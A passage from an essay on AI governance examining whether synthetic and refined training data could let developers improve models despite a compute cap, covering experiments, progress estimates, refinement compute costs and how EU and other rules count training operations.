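Making the rephraser larger than 1 billion weights brought no consistent benefit. Other teams found a similar plateau. *BeyondWeb* reports little gain from making the rephraser larger than 3 billion weights, and *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found text from a 70-billion-weight Llama model no better than text from the 8-billion version.

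Kotha, Schmidt and Hashimoto (2025), in *Self-Improvement via Synthetic Data Augmentation*, asked whether a model could learn from its own rephrasings without a stronger model. Llama 3.1 8B improved by 16.6% on questions about a small set of documents, compared with at most 3.5% from training on the original documents. On anatomy questions, with a textbook as the source, the gain was only 3.0%. Using a rephraser with 70 billion weights instead of 8 billion improved results on the first test by just another 1.2%. The researchers concluded that repeating the cycle looks less promising than the initial gain suggests, because an improved model would write data hardly better than its predecessor's.

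Tramel's explanation is that a rephraser only has to change the format, which takes little intelligence. If so, a stronger generator should help more on tasks that demand more of it, and there is some evidence that it does. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) reports that a stronger generator helped when it had to write new documents. However, a more capable model does not always write better data. The same paper cites a case where QwQ-32B, a mid-sized reasoning model, wrote better training data for mathematics and code than the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

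Karpathy's picture has therefore proved accurate as a description of how developers work, but rephrasing alone yields something closer to one large improvement than a series of them. Further improvements would have to come from harder work, such as writing new material or solving problems. Karpathy was also describing how small models could become good, which is a claim about cost and does not imply that the best models would become better.

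### Where refinement breaks down

The best-known failure is model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that when each generation of a model trains only on the output of the previous one, rare content disappears and outputs become more alike. Rare content can disappear by chance alone. If one document in a thousand concerns some unusual subject, and a model that has learned this proportion perfectly writes a thousand documents for its successor, the chance that none of them concerns the subject is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, the successor never encounters the subject and can't pass it on. Nothing reverses these losses, so they accumulate over generations.

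Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that keeping the original data largely prevents the problem, because the unusual subject then returns in every generation's training set, even if the sampling missed it. Developers who rephrase text generally keep the originals. Maini and colleagues used half original text, as did Niklaus and colleagues in their standard setup. Tramel cites an experiment in which a mix of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text made training five to ten times faster, though purely synthetic text did no better than web text alone.

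Rephrasing also loses less variety than free generation, since every output starts from a different human document. Jiang and colleagues measured variety by how much pairs of texts overlapped in their two-word phrases. Overlap was nearly the same in raw forum posts (0.0037) and cleaned versions (0.0038), but about three times as high in conversations that Gemini had generated from a general prompt (0.012). Collapse is therefore a weak reason to expect refinement to stop working for developers who keep their human text, though it is a real danger for those who discard it.

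The lack of a reliable checker is a more serious limit. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 2% of wrong ones. If a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts, 1,000 attempts yield 50 correct solutions and 19 wrong ones that the checker accepts, so 28% of the new training data is wrong. On harder problems, where new ability would matter most, the model might succeed in only 1% of its attempts, and the accepted wrong solutions would then outnumber the correct ones by about two to one.

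In many fields the only available checker is another model, which has its own faults. Tan and colleagues noticed that their judge at first preferred passages that felt complete over passages that made sense in context. Further training on examples with known labels corrected this, but nobody has such labels for decades of good management or for research taste.

*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, describes the dispute over how much this matters. Tom Davidson of Forethought expects AI systems to develop a more efficient way of learning in fields where answers are easy to check, then apply it elsewhere with only a little real-world data. Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, replies that much of the necessary data does not exist, because it is tacit knowledge or depends on studies that nobody has run. He suspects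 that even if every employee at the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, developers would need months of recordings to begin, and the first attempt would fail. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for leading laboratories, reports that human expertise already limits how fast these environments can be made.

Self-driving cars are a useful precedent for Reed's side. The chess program AlphaZero mastered the game after four hours of playing against itself, but self-driving cars took decades because safety and practical constraints slowed every round of learning. The two sides mostly disagree about timing, though. A shortage of people or programs that can check a model's work could delay progress in messy fields by years, but a ceiling on capability has to hold for longer than that.

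### Whether refinement moves the frontier

Distillation makes existing abilities cheaper to reach but does not extend them. In an essay, Epoch AI examines how much it can help developers with little compute, including many Chinese and open-model companies. In 2025, MiniMax and Zhipu AI together spent less than a tenth as much on compute as Anthropic did.

Such companies can invent better methods faster than the leaders, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Only the first could put them ahead. According to the essay, they probably won't manage this, because testing new methods takes a lot of compute and most of the notable inventions, including reasoning models, came from companies that had plenty of it. Copying methods takes time, and leaders can copy too. Academics who set out to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures,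 got fairly close within seven months. After copying a method, a language-model company would still need perhaps three months for a training run, while the leaders moved on.

Training on a leader's outputs, known as distillation, helps more. Olmo 3, an open model whose developers used distillation among other methods, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. OpenAI's "mini" models seem to have several times fewer weights than the models they are based on, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time. The essay's guess, based on what it describes as patchy evidence, is that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Narrow skills are easier to copy than broad ability, and a leader can always keep its best model private.

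Jiang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect a limit on synthetic data in general. By a result called the data-processing inequality, no processing of a dataset can add information about the world that was not in it. If W is the world, D the data that trained a model and S the text that the model then writes,

I(W; S) ≤ I(W; D)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A student that learns only from S cannot know more about the world than D contained.

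But the inequality limits only information, and ability also depends on computation. The rules of chess fit on a page and in principle determine the best move in every position, but knowing them doesn't make someone a good player. AlphaZero started from the rules and reached superhuman play through computation. Language models likewise don't extract everything their training data implies, which is why Kotha and colleagues could improve one by training it on its own rephrasings. A checker also adds information when it uses something outside the dataset, such as the result of running a program or an experiment.

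A student model can outperform its teacher when someone knows the right answers. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a small Gemini model to remove private information, using 10,000 practice sentences that contained computer-generated private strings. They knew the correct output because a program had inserted the strings. The small model became better at this narrow task than Gemini Pro 1.5, the larger model that had written similar sentences for them. In a broader example, Tramel notes that Phi-4, a Microsoft model with only 14 billion weights and about 40% synthetic training data, outscored GPT-4o on GPQA and MATH. Phi-4 was not better overall, and carefully chosen data may suit those tests especially well.

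AI systems have produced mathematical results that no teacher could have supplied. *From AGI to ASI* lists, among other results, a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, an open problem about the speed-up that quantum computers can offer. The proof is written in a language that lets a computer verify each step. No training set contained it, but once a system has found and checked it, developers can train the next model on it and on any other proofs that took a long search to find.

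Filtering and rephrasing can also improve a model without distilling a stronger one. When a strong model rewrites text for a weak one, some of the benefit may come from the strong model's knowledge. But that can't explain why a rephraser with 1 billion weights helped a 6.2-billion-weight model about as much as a 27-billion-weight rephraser did. *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a Stanford thesis (Yang, 2026), describes a model that improved its own pretraining with text it had generated from a fixed set of human documents, without any stronger teacher. A leading developer could use these methods on its largest training run and get a better model than the same compute would otherwise have produced.

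It is hard to tell how much refined data helps the largest models, because the published experiments are small. In *BeyondWeb*, the gain over ordinary web text was about 7 percentage points whether the model had 1, 3 or 8 billion weights. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) found that larger models benefited more, but the largest it compared had 1.5 billion weights. Leading laboratories train far larger models on data they have already refined heavily, and the remaining gains there could be much smaller.

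The size of those gains matters for a ceiling on pretraining, but less for one that also has to limit gains from reinforcement learning. Even without a stronger model to copy from, a developer that had reached a compute cap could keep collecting checked solutions to harder and harder problems by spending compute on each attempt. Refinement can therefore improve models beyond the current frontier in fields with good checkers. A ceiling that didn't limit refinement would need its compute cap to cover the compute used for these attempts too.

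## How much of recent progress came from data

In controlled comparisons, refined data can cut the compute that a model needs several-fold. How much of the field's actual progress it explains is harder to establish, because forecasters usually measure the growth of compute and call everything left over "algorithmic progress". In August 2025 Beren Millidge, whose argument the Epoch AI essay relays, objected to that name. In effect, he splits the compute multiplier in two:

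compute multiplier = data multiplier × method multiplier

He claims that a large part of what people call algorithmic progress, though not all of it, is really progress in data.

### Millidge's evidence

Millidge relies on his own experience in the field and says he has no detailed evidence. His main observation is that training methods and model designs stayed essentially the same from 2022 to 2024, while models became much better. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design and training procedure as Meta's older Llama 2, yet performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on a larger collection that included much synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge credits nearly all of the improvement to this difference in data.

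That comparison is weaker than it looks, because training on more tokens also uses more compute, so some of Qwen3's advantage must come from the extra compute. Microsoft's Phi models are a better example, because Millidge cites them for improvements at a fixed size and a fixed amount of compute. He also cites spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell labelled data, each have revenue of around $1 billion, and he believes most of it comes from large AI laboratories. But this spending reflects what the laboratories expected to gain from the data, which may differ from what they gained.

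Millidge uses "better data" to mean data closer to the tasks people test. He compares the result to the Flynn effect, the long rise in human IQ scores. A pupil whose parents have prepared her for an exam since birth will beat an equally gifted pupil who has never seen one. Llama 2 would probably still beat Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008, which no benchmark covers. If much of the progress came from matching training data to tests, anyone relying on benchmark scores will overestimate how much capability a limit on refinement would hold back. But much of that data covers mathematics and programming, which are useful well beyond the tests.

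Millidge thought the balance was starting to shift in 2025, as reinforcement learning began to work and large laboratories adopted new model designs. He also proposed settling the question by holding compute fixed, training both an old and a new design on both an old and a new dataset, and seeing which change matters more. He said he would bet heavily on the datasets.

### Seven model recipes and seven datasets

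In September 2026, Patel and Han published a larger version of that experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe and one public dataset. A recipe covers the network's design and how developers train it, including the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a fully open model. The datasets start with OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They end with UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection whose makers trained a classifier to predict which text would improve a model.

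Patel and Han trained combinations of these from scratch with five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. For each combination and budget, they tried several model sizes and used the loss on unseen text from the same dataset to find the best one. They could not use loss to rank the finished models, which had learned from different kinds of text, so they used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

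Patel and Han then converted the scores into compute multipliers. If a model trained on the 2019 data needs 10¹⁹ FLOP to reach some score, and the same recipe with the 2025 data needs only 8.3 × 10¹⁷, the multiplier for data is 12, which is what they found. The multiplier for model recipes over the same period was 3.7.

The twelvefold gain came from better text, not more of it. The best model for 10¹⁹ FLOP has about 260 million weights and trains on about 6 billion tokens, according to the scaling law of Besiroglu and colleagues. OpenWebText, one of the older datasets, already has more than 6 billion tokens.

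Patel and Han also checked whether a better recipe needs better data to work. With a budget of 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, they trained all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset and fitted a simple formula to the scores:

score = average + effect of the recipe + effect of the dataset

The separate effects of recipe and dataset accounted for 88% of the variance in scores. The remaining 12% includes any interaction between the two and the noise from training each combination only once. A good recipe therefore raised the score by roughly the same amount whichever dataset it was used with.

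The compute savings from better data and better model design overlap. Data alone gives a 12.0-fold saving and model design alone gives 3.7-fold, so together they would give 44-fold if they were independent. Patel and Han report a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, which comes to only about 15-fold over six years. Data's share of that gain therefore depends on which improvement is counted first. If data is counted first, it supplies 12-fold of the 15-fold gain, or 92% on a logarithmic scale, and model design adds a factor of only 1.25. If model design is counted first, data adds a factor of about 4, or 52%. Data accounts for at least half of the gain either way, but comparing 12.0 with 3.7 makes the split look more precise than it is.

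*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports a similar overlap among changes to the model itself. Multiplying the gains from each change predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the changes together gave only 7.9-fold. Multiplying published gains, including those from rephrasing and filtering data, is therefore likely to overestimate what a developer can get from all of them at once.

### What the experiment could not test

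The largest of these runs used a hundred-thousandth of the 10²⁴ FLOP at which the draft treaty would ban training. Patel and Han give a reason why data quality may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn the useful parts of their data even when much of it is junk. In a small model, each poor page takes up space that a good one could have used. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which developers must then repeat. Leading developers need a lot of text because they train their models on up to a hundred times as many tokens as the scaling law recommends. They do this because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

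Small runs also miss much of the value of better model design. Patel and Han think its main contribution was to make very large runs possible. As models grow, training can become unstable or very slow, and chips can run out of memory. Many of the best-known inventions in model design address these problems. Patel and Han saw some unstable training even in their own small runs, but they consider those runs too small to show many of the gains. Under a compute cap, such inventions would lose much of their value, since nobody could legally do the larger runs that need them. The experiment may therefore be a better guide to progress under a cap than to past progress.

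The choice of benchmarks affects the ranking of datasets. The Pile, which adds scientific papers, computer code and patents to web text, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han found this unsurprising, because OLMES consists mostly of questions in ordinary English and training on patents does little to improve a model's score. They expect quite different data to do well on tests of programming or problem-solving. The figures for model recipes have an additional weakness, because results are sensitive to the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, and Patel and Han could tune it only to a limited extent.

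The main omission is synthetic data, such as the questions and worked solutions that Millidge considers so important. The experiment also left out all reinforcement learning, to which Patel and Han attribute many of the gains of the past two years. Most of the datasets are selections from Common Crawl, so the experiment mainly measures filtering and the extraction of clean text from web pages. Some of that work involved no model and would not count as refinement even on the broad reading. The results support Millidge's view that datasets matter more than model design for small pretrained models, but his larger claim, about the best models and the data made specially for them, remains untested.

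Gains from filtering are also limited, because developers are selecting better pages from much the same web, and once they have found the best ones they cannot repeat the gain. Patel and Han expect the main source of progress in pretraining to stall if synthetic data does not extend the supply, though they say they have no particular reason to think this will happen.

### What these rates would mean under a compute cap

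The catch-up formula turns the yearly rates into delays. The table assumes a cap that leaves developers a factor of 100 short of the compute behind some existing capability:

| What keeps improving | Gain from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and model design | about 15× | 1.57× | 10.2 |
| Data only | 12.0× | 1.51× | 11.2 |
| Model design only | 3.7× | 1.24× | 21.4 |

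With a cap on compute alone, developers would catch up in about 10 years. If regulators also stopped all improvement in data, catching up would take about 21 years. If they froze model design instead, the delay would grow by only about one year. On these figures, limiting data adds far more to a compute cap than limiting model design does, which is the best quantitative support available for limiting both compute and data. But the figures also pose a problem for step 3 of the argument, because even with compute capped and data frozen, developers would eventually pass the ceiling by improving model design alone.

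These figures illustrate the argument and are not a forecast of a cap's effects. They depend on rates measured on models of a few hundred million weights also holding for models a thousand times larger, and on easy benchmarks representing capability in general. They leave out all gains from post-training. They also keep each rate fixed, although a ban on refining data would move many of the people who do that work into model design, where progress might then be faster than 1.24-fold a year. A cap that also limited experiments would tend to slow that progress. The comparison between the rows is more informative than the dates, because a limit that halves the logarithm of the yearly gain doubles the delay, whatever the size of the gap.

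### Why other estimates are higher

At Ho and colleagues' estimated rate of about threefold a year, the same gap would close in 4.2 years instead of 10. The 95% interval in their 2024 paper corresponds to a yearly gain of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Patel and Han also credit Ho and colleagues with a threefold rate, but they quote a far wider interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold. Across that range, the gap would take between 13 months and 11 years to close. Only the wider interval includes Patel and Han's own figure of 1.57-fold, which is near its lower end.

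Other estimates are close to the threefold rate, but they offer limited confirmation of it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares Epoch AI's eight-month halving time, Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of about fourfold a year, and the roughly threefold figure that Gundlach and colleagues derived from the falling prices of open models. Amodei's figure is an executive's guess, and the other two measure different things, since a model's price also depends on how cheaply a company can run it.

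Anson Ho writes in an essay for Epoch AI that published estimates of software progress in pretraining range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. He also describes a serious objection to the method in his own 2024 paper, which treats software quality as depending only on the date, as if every laboratory had the same methods and data in any given year. Some laboratories have much better methods and data than others. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that the assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

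Ho still thinks that software improves several-fold a year, partly because of direct comparisons. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about the same training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU. He estimates a yearly gain of two- to fivefold by comparing gpt-oss-20b with other GPT models. This comparison includes every kind of improvement, so it doesn't show how much came from data.

### Improvements that grow with the size of the run

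Much of the difference between the high and low estimates may be due to scale. If a new design makes loss fall faster as compute increases, its multiplier is larger in larger runs. Suppose that the loss above the floor is a × C^(−p) for an old design and b × C^(−q) for a new one, with q greater than p. The new design matches the old one at compute C when it uses

C′ = (b/a)^(1/q) × C^(p/q)

and its multiplier is the ratio of the two:

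C/C′ = (a/b)^(1/q) × C^(1 − p/q)

If p and q are equal, the last exponent is zero and the multiplier is the same for every run. If q is greater than p, the multiplier rises with C, even if nobody invents anything new.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tests this with models of 1.6 million to 29 million weights. The researchers trained a modern transformer, a "retro" transformer without four of the main changes made since 2017, and an older LSTM. The two transformers improved with compute at nearly the same rate, so the changes since 2017 gave a roughly constant benefit. The LSTM improved more slowly. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach an easy target loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

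The researchers then extended these curves to the much larger models of 2023 and added estimates from other work. They could explain a 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM. The switch to the transformer contributed a factor of 352, and the change to Chinchilla's balance between model size and training tokens contributed another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the gain. Many smaller changes, most of which each saved less than half of the compute, make up the rest.

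The compute behind notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, and the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with it. The measured rate of progress also depends on the starting point. Progress can look exponential when models are compared with an LSTM and disappear when they are compared with an early transformer, because all the growth comes from the gap between the two designs. This would help explain why Patel and Han found such slow progress in model design, since they started from GPT-2, which was already a transformer.

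Ho and colleagues estimate a total gain of 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023, while *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds less than 100-fold in small models. This gap is weak evidence for Millidge's view, because the paper attributes most of it to scale. The paper leaves data out of its totals because the published estimate, at most threefold, was too uncertain.

The two sides also measure different things. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares how well models predict text, whereas Millidge considers how well they do the tasks people care about. Ten million synthetic mathematics problems could greatly raise a model's score on a mathematics test while barely changing its loss on ordinary web pages. Scale may therefore explain most of the historical reduction in loss, and data may explain most of the recent gains on benchmarks.

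Epoch AI thinks both better data and scale-dependence are needed to explain recent progress. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, the essay's best guess, DeepSeek-V3 should be a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, but the two designs look too similar for that. Distillation and synthetic data could account for part of the difference. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. Yet some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress. Scale-dependence gives only about 2.2-fold a year at 10²³ FLOP, and it cannot easily explain why models improved in the year before the essay, when training compute grew little. Ho thinks better data is the more likely cause of that recent improvement.

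A compute cap would freeze gains that depend on scale but do much less to slow gains from better data, which small training runs can also use. The larger data's share of recent progress, the weaker a compute cap is on its own.

### Anthropic's faster progress in 2026

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing.

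The public evidence relies on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that other analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change.

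If compute did not speed up, the compute multiplier must have. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that it must have sped up by more than a factor of two. Let c be the yearly growth of compute and s the yearly growth of the multiplier, both as logarithms, so that effective compute grows by c + s. For the total to double while c stays the same, the multiplier has to grow by

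2(c + s) − c = 2s + c

which is 2 + c/s times its old rate. If compute used to contribute as much as the multiplier did, the multiplier now grows three times as fast. If compute contributed half as much, the answer is 2.5. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, suggests a range of about 2.5 to 3.

None of this shows that data was the cause. The multiplier includes everything other than physical compute, such as cleaner text, synthetic problems, new model designs and better reinforcement learning. METR estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but this doesn't show which part of training improved, since an AI system can test a new data filter as readily as a new optimiser. Patel and Han report the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that data work is especially suited to automation, because an AI researcher can train on different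 datasets and compare the results. If so, AI assistance may have sped up progress partly through data, but nobody has published evidence of how large that part is.

METR may have seen evidence of how much recent progress came from data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as saying that Anthropic provided separate metrics for pretraining, reinforcement learning and the compute each used. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Anthropic's Mythos model also brought an unusually large jump in capability. The company credited the gains it could identify to human research but withheld the details, so outsiders can't tell whether the jump came from data, model design or something else.

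Even compute may have played a larger part than METR's conclusion suggests. METR excludes faster growth in training compute, but laboratories also use compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that once AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute with which to test their ideas. He uses a model in which

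software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If both inputs increase by the same factor, compute accounts for 45% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli concludes that AI's own share of the acceleration is then below half, and that this favours rules that restrict compute for research. He infers what Anthropic did from what it had reason to do, not from a record of its actions. If he is right, a compute cap that covered experiments as well as final training runs would also slow the growth of the multiplier, including the part that comes from better data.

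### A late gain from reinforcement learning

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024 by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, gives a simpler explanation for Anthropic's faster progress. The best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and almost all of that change came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but public data are enough to show that their scores began to rise about twice as fast in late 2025.

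Each company doubled its rate of improvement once, at a different time. The best scores in the industry are not rising about four times as fast as they did before 2024, as they should be if AI assistance had caused a new acceleration on top of the old one. Most people attribute OpenAI's change to large-scale reinforcement learning, since AI agents were not yet good enough in 2024 to speed up research much. nostalgebraist asks why the same explanation should not hold for Anthropic, about a year later.

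The kinds of task on which models have improved fit this account. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress accelerated on three measures that focus on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, which gave models no external tools and resembles recent reinforcement learning less closely. But the WeirdML V2 data included only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could have missed a change.

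METR partly agrees with nostalgebraist about the early part of the period, since it also thinks that factors other than AI assistance influenced the acceleration in late 2025. They differ on what has kept progress fast since then. Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump with no lasting change of pace, but that Anthropic's internal models rule this out and raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. This doesn't count against nostalgebraist's account, because he also expects a lasting change. OpenAI's scores kept rising at their new rate after 2024. METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current pace are redacted, so outsiders cannot weigh them against nostalgebraist's.

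This disagreement affects what a ceiling would have to limit. If nostalgebraist is right, the recent acceleration comes from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. That counts as data refinement on the broad reading and takes a lot of compute, so it could be slowed either by a limit on refinement or by a compute cap that covered reinforcement learning. If METR is right, most of the acceleration comes from AI systems doing research, and a limit on training data would slow only the part of their work that goes into data.

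## Whether one input can make up for the other

Anthropic's recent models improved faster without faster growth in training compute, so something else caused the speedup. Step 2 of the argument is the more specific claim that compute and refined data can each raise capability while the other stays fixed.

Two toy formulas show why this matters. Let Q stand for capability, C for compute and R for the refinement of training data, and let all three equal 1 at the start. Suppose first that

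Q = C^0.5 × R^0.5

If regulators freeze C and developers quadruple R, Q doubles. A hundredfold increase in R raises Q tenfold, and Q has no upper limit as long as R keeps growing. Inputs that can replace each other like this are substitutes, and a lasting ceiling has to limit both. Now suppose that

Q = min(C, R)

so that Q equals the smaller of the two. If R quadruples while C stays frozen, Q remains at 1. These inputs are complements, like engines and car bodies, and one limit is enough.

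Many cases lie in between. If

Q = 2 / (1/C + 1/R)

then quadrupling R raises Q to 1.6, and no amount of R can raise it above 2. A cap on compute alone would hold a ceiling at 2 or higher, but not a lower one. Economists describe this whole family of formulas with one number, the elasticity of substitution, written σ. It is 1 in the first formula, 0 in the second and 0.5 in the third. When σ is below 1, freezing one input puts an upper bound on the result.

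### Data and compute in a training run

Effective compute is physical compute times a multiplier, so it resembles the first formula. Experiments on small models support that form. In Patel and Han's runs of 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, scores rose with more compute on the same data and with newer data at the same compute. Under the second formula, only improving the scarcer input could have raised scores. In *BeyondWeb*, too, the gain from refined data hardly depended on model size.

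Nobody has published a comparison like Patel and Han's at 10²⁴ FLOP. They found that the effects of recipe and dataset are mostly additive, but they tested this at a single compute budget, so the finding doesn't help predict the result at 10²⁴ FLOP. Their experiments also used existing datasets, so they can't show how far R would keep rising if developers had to do all further refinement under a cap.

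The opposite case, in which refinement is frozen and compute grows, looks more like the third formula. Developers who may not generate or rewrite text have only what people have written, so the term B/D^β in the scaling law stays the same however large the model is. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, that term is 0.032 nats for 15 trillion tokens, the size of Hugging Face's web collection. Unlimited compute on that fixed collection would therefore get no closer to the loss floor than a run of about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP with as much text as it could use.

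That figure is rough because it extrapolates far beyond the training runs used to fit the constants, and it leaves out private text and the benefit of training on the same text more than once. It also covers only pretraining loss. Still, it suggests that compute can make up for frozen data for a while but not indefinitely.

### What refinement costs

Since refinement uses compute, a compute limit may restrain it too. A model performs about two operations per weight to produce a token, so a model with N weights needs about 2N FLOP for each token it writes. (If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, N is the number in use.) Rewriting 10¹³ tokens with an 8-billion-weight model takes

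2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10¹³ = 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP

which is 16% of the 10²⁴ FLOP that the draft treaty would allow for a training run. A model with 100 billion active weights would need 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the cap.

Checked solutions can cost much more per token, because the model also has to write the attempts that fail. With R1's 37 billion active weights, the 4 billion tokens that DeepSeek used to distil it took about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to write, if DeepSeek discarded nothing. If only one attempt in 1,000 had been correct, the same amount of usable text would have cost a thousand times as much. The table compares these jobs with a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP:

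| Refinement job | FLOP | Share of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| A 100-million-weight classifier reads 15 trillion tokens | 3 × 10²¹ | 0.3% |
| A 1-billion-weight model rewrites 10 trillion tokens | 2 × 10²² | 2% |
| An 8-billion-weight model rewrites 10 trillion tokens | 1.6 × 10²³ | 16% |
| A model with 100 billion active weights rewrites 10 trillion tokens | 2 × 10²⁴ | 200% |
| R1 writes 4 billion tokens of correct solutions, with 1 success in 20 attempts | 6 × 10²¹ | 0.6% |
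| The same, with 1 success in 1,000 | 3 × 10²³ | 30% |
| The same, with 1 success in 10,000 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 300% |

The figures for rewriting leave out the cost of reading the original pages, which would roughly double them.

A cap that counted data generation would hardly affect filtering or rewriting with small models, and Niklaus and colleagues found no consistent benefit from using rewriting models larger than 1 billion weights. Even rewriting with the 8-billion-weight model may be worth the compute. Suppose a developer uses 16% of a 10²⁴ FLOP cap on rewriting and 84% on training. If the new text cuts the compute needed to a third, as Maini and colleagues found with small models, the training run would match one that used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on ordinary text. The developer would probably use less than 16% on rewriting, because the best split of 10²⁴ FLOP between model size and training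 data calls for only 1.7 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data for Phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as pretraining the model, and describes this as a relatively extreme case.

A compute cap would limit rewriting with very large models and the search for solutions that a model rarely finds. The next model is most likely to learn something new from those rare solutions, so on the broad reading of refinement the cap would restrain an important part of it. But training on the first solutions can reduce the compute needed to find more. If it raises the success rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the next batch of similar problems takes a hundredth as much compute.

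Data generation is also easier to hide than training. The chips in a large training run must constantly exchange information because they all adjust the same weights, but machines rewriting documents can work separately. If an H100 is as fast as Scher and colleagues estimate, sixteen unconnected groups of sixteen chips could finish the 8-billion-weight job in a week, and none of them would look like a large training run.

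### Which operations the rules count

Existing rules differ on how much of this compute to count toward the model that trains on the data. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Developers of such models have extra duties, such as assessing risks, but may still train and sell them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that a developer that trains on synthetic data that isn't public should include in the total the operations that produced it, including those that produced data it later discarded. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it should count the compute used to generate all 100.

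The European Commission lets developers leave some related compute out of their totals. They need not count the compute used to generate public synthetic data, because they may be unable to tell such data from other public text. They can also leave out the compute used to train teacher models for distillation and reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Experiments are also exempt if they improve the model only through lessons that humans learn from them. It isn't clear how this exemption applies when AI systems run the experiments and draw the lessons.

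The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Since August 2026, that enforcement has included fines. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Distillation on a few billion tokens would normally use far less.

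A Biden administration executive order, no longer in force, counted less. According to Epoch AI, it included pretraining and post-training but not synthetic data generation. The *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human, a 2025 essay by Anthony Aguirre, propose counting far more. The total would cover every computation that could have changed a model's output, including the preparation of its data and the training of any model that supplied the data. A distilled model's total would therefore include its teacher's training. The total would exclude the computation behind any input that a human had significantly changed, as well as models that people trained and then discarded on their own judgement. Aguirre's example of a limit is 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the treaty's.

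Suppose that a teacher took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and 3 × 10²³ to write a dataset, and that a student took 5 × 10²³ to train on it. The student's total depends on the rule:

| Rule | Operations counted | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Biden order | Student's training | 5 × 10²³ |
| EU guidelines, private dataset | Student's training and the writing of the data | 8 × 10²³ |
| EU guidelines, public dataset | Student's training | 5 × 10²³ |
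| *Keep the Future Human* | All of these and the teacher's training | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |

With a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, every rule except Aguirre's would allow the student. His rule would restrain refinement the most using only a compute limit, but inspectors would have to trace where every large dataset came from and decide what counts as a significant human change. Developers would also have a reason to pay people for light editing.

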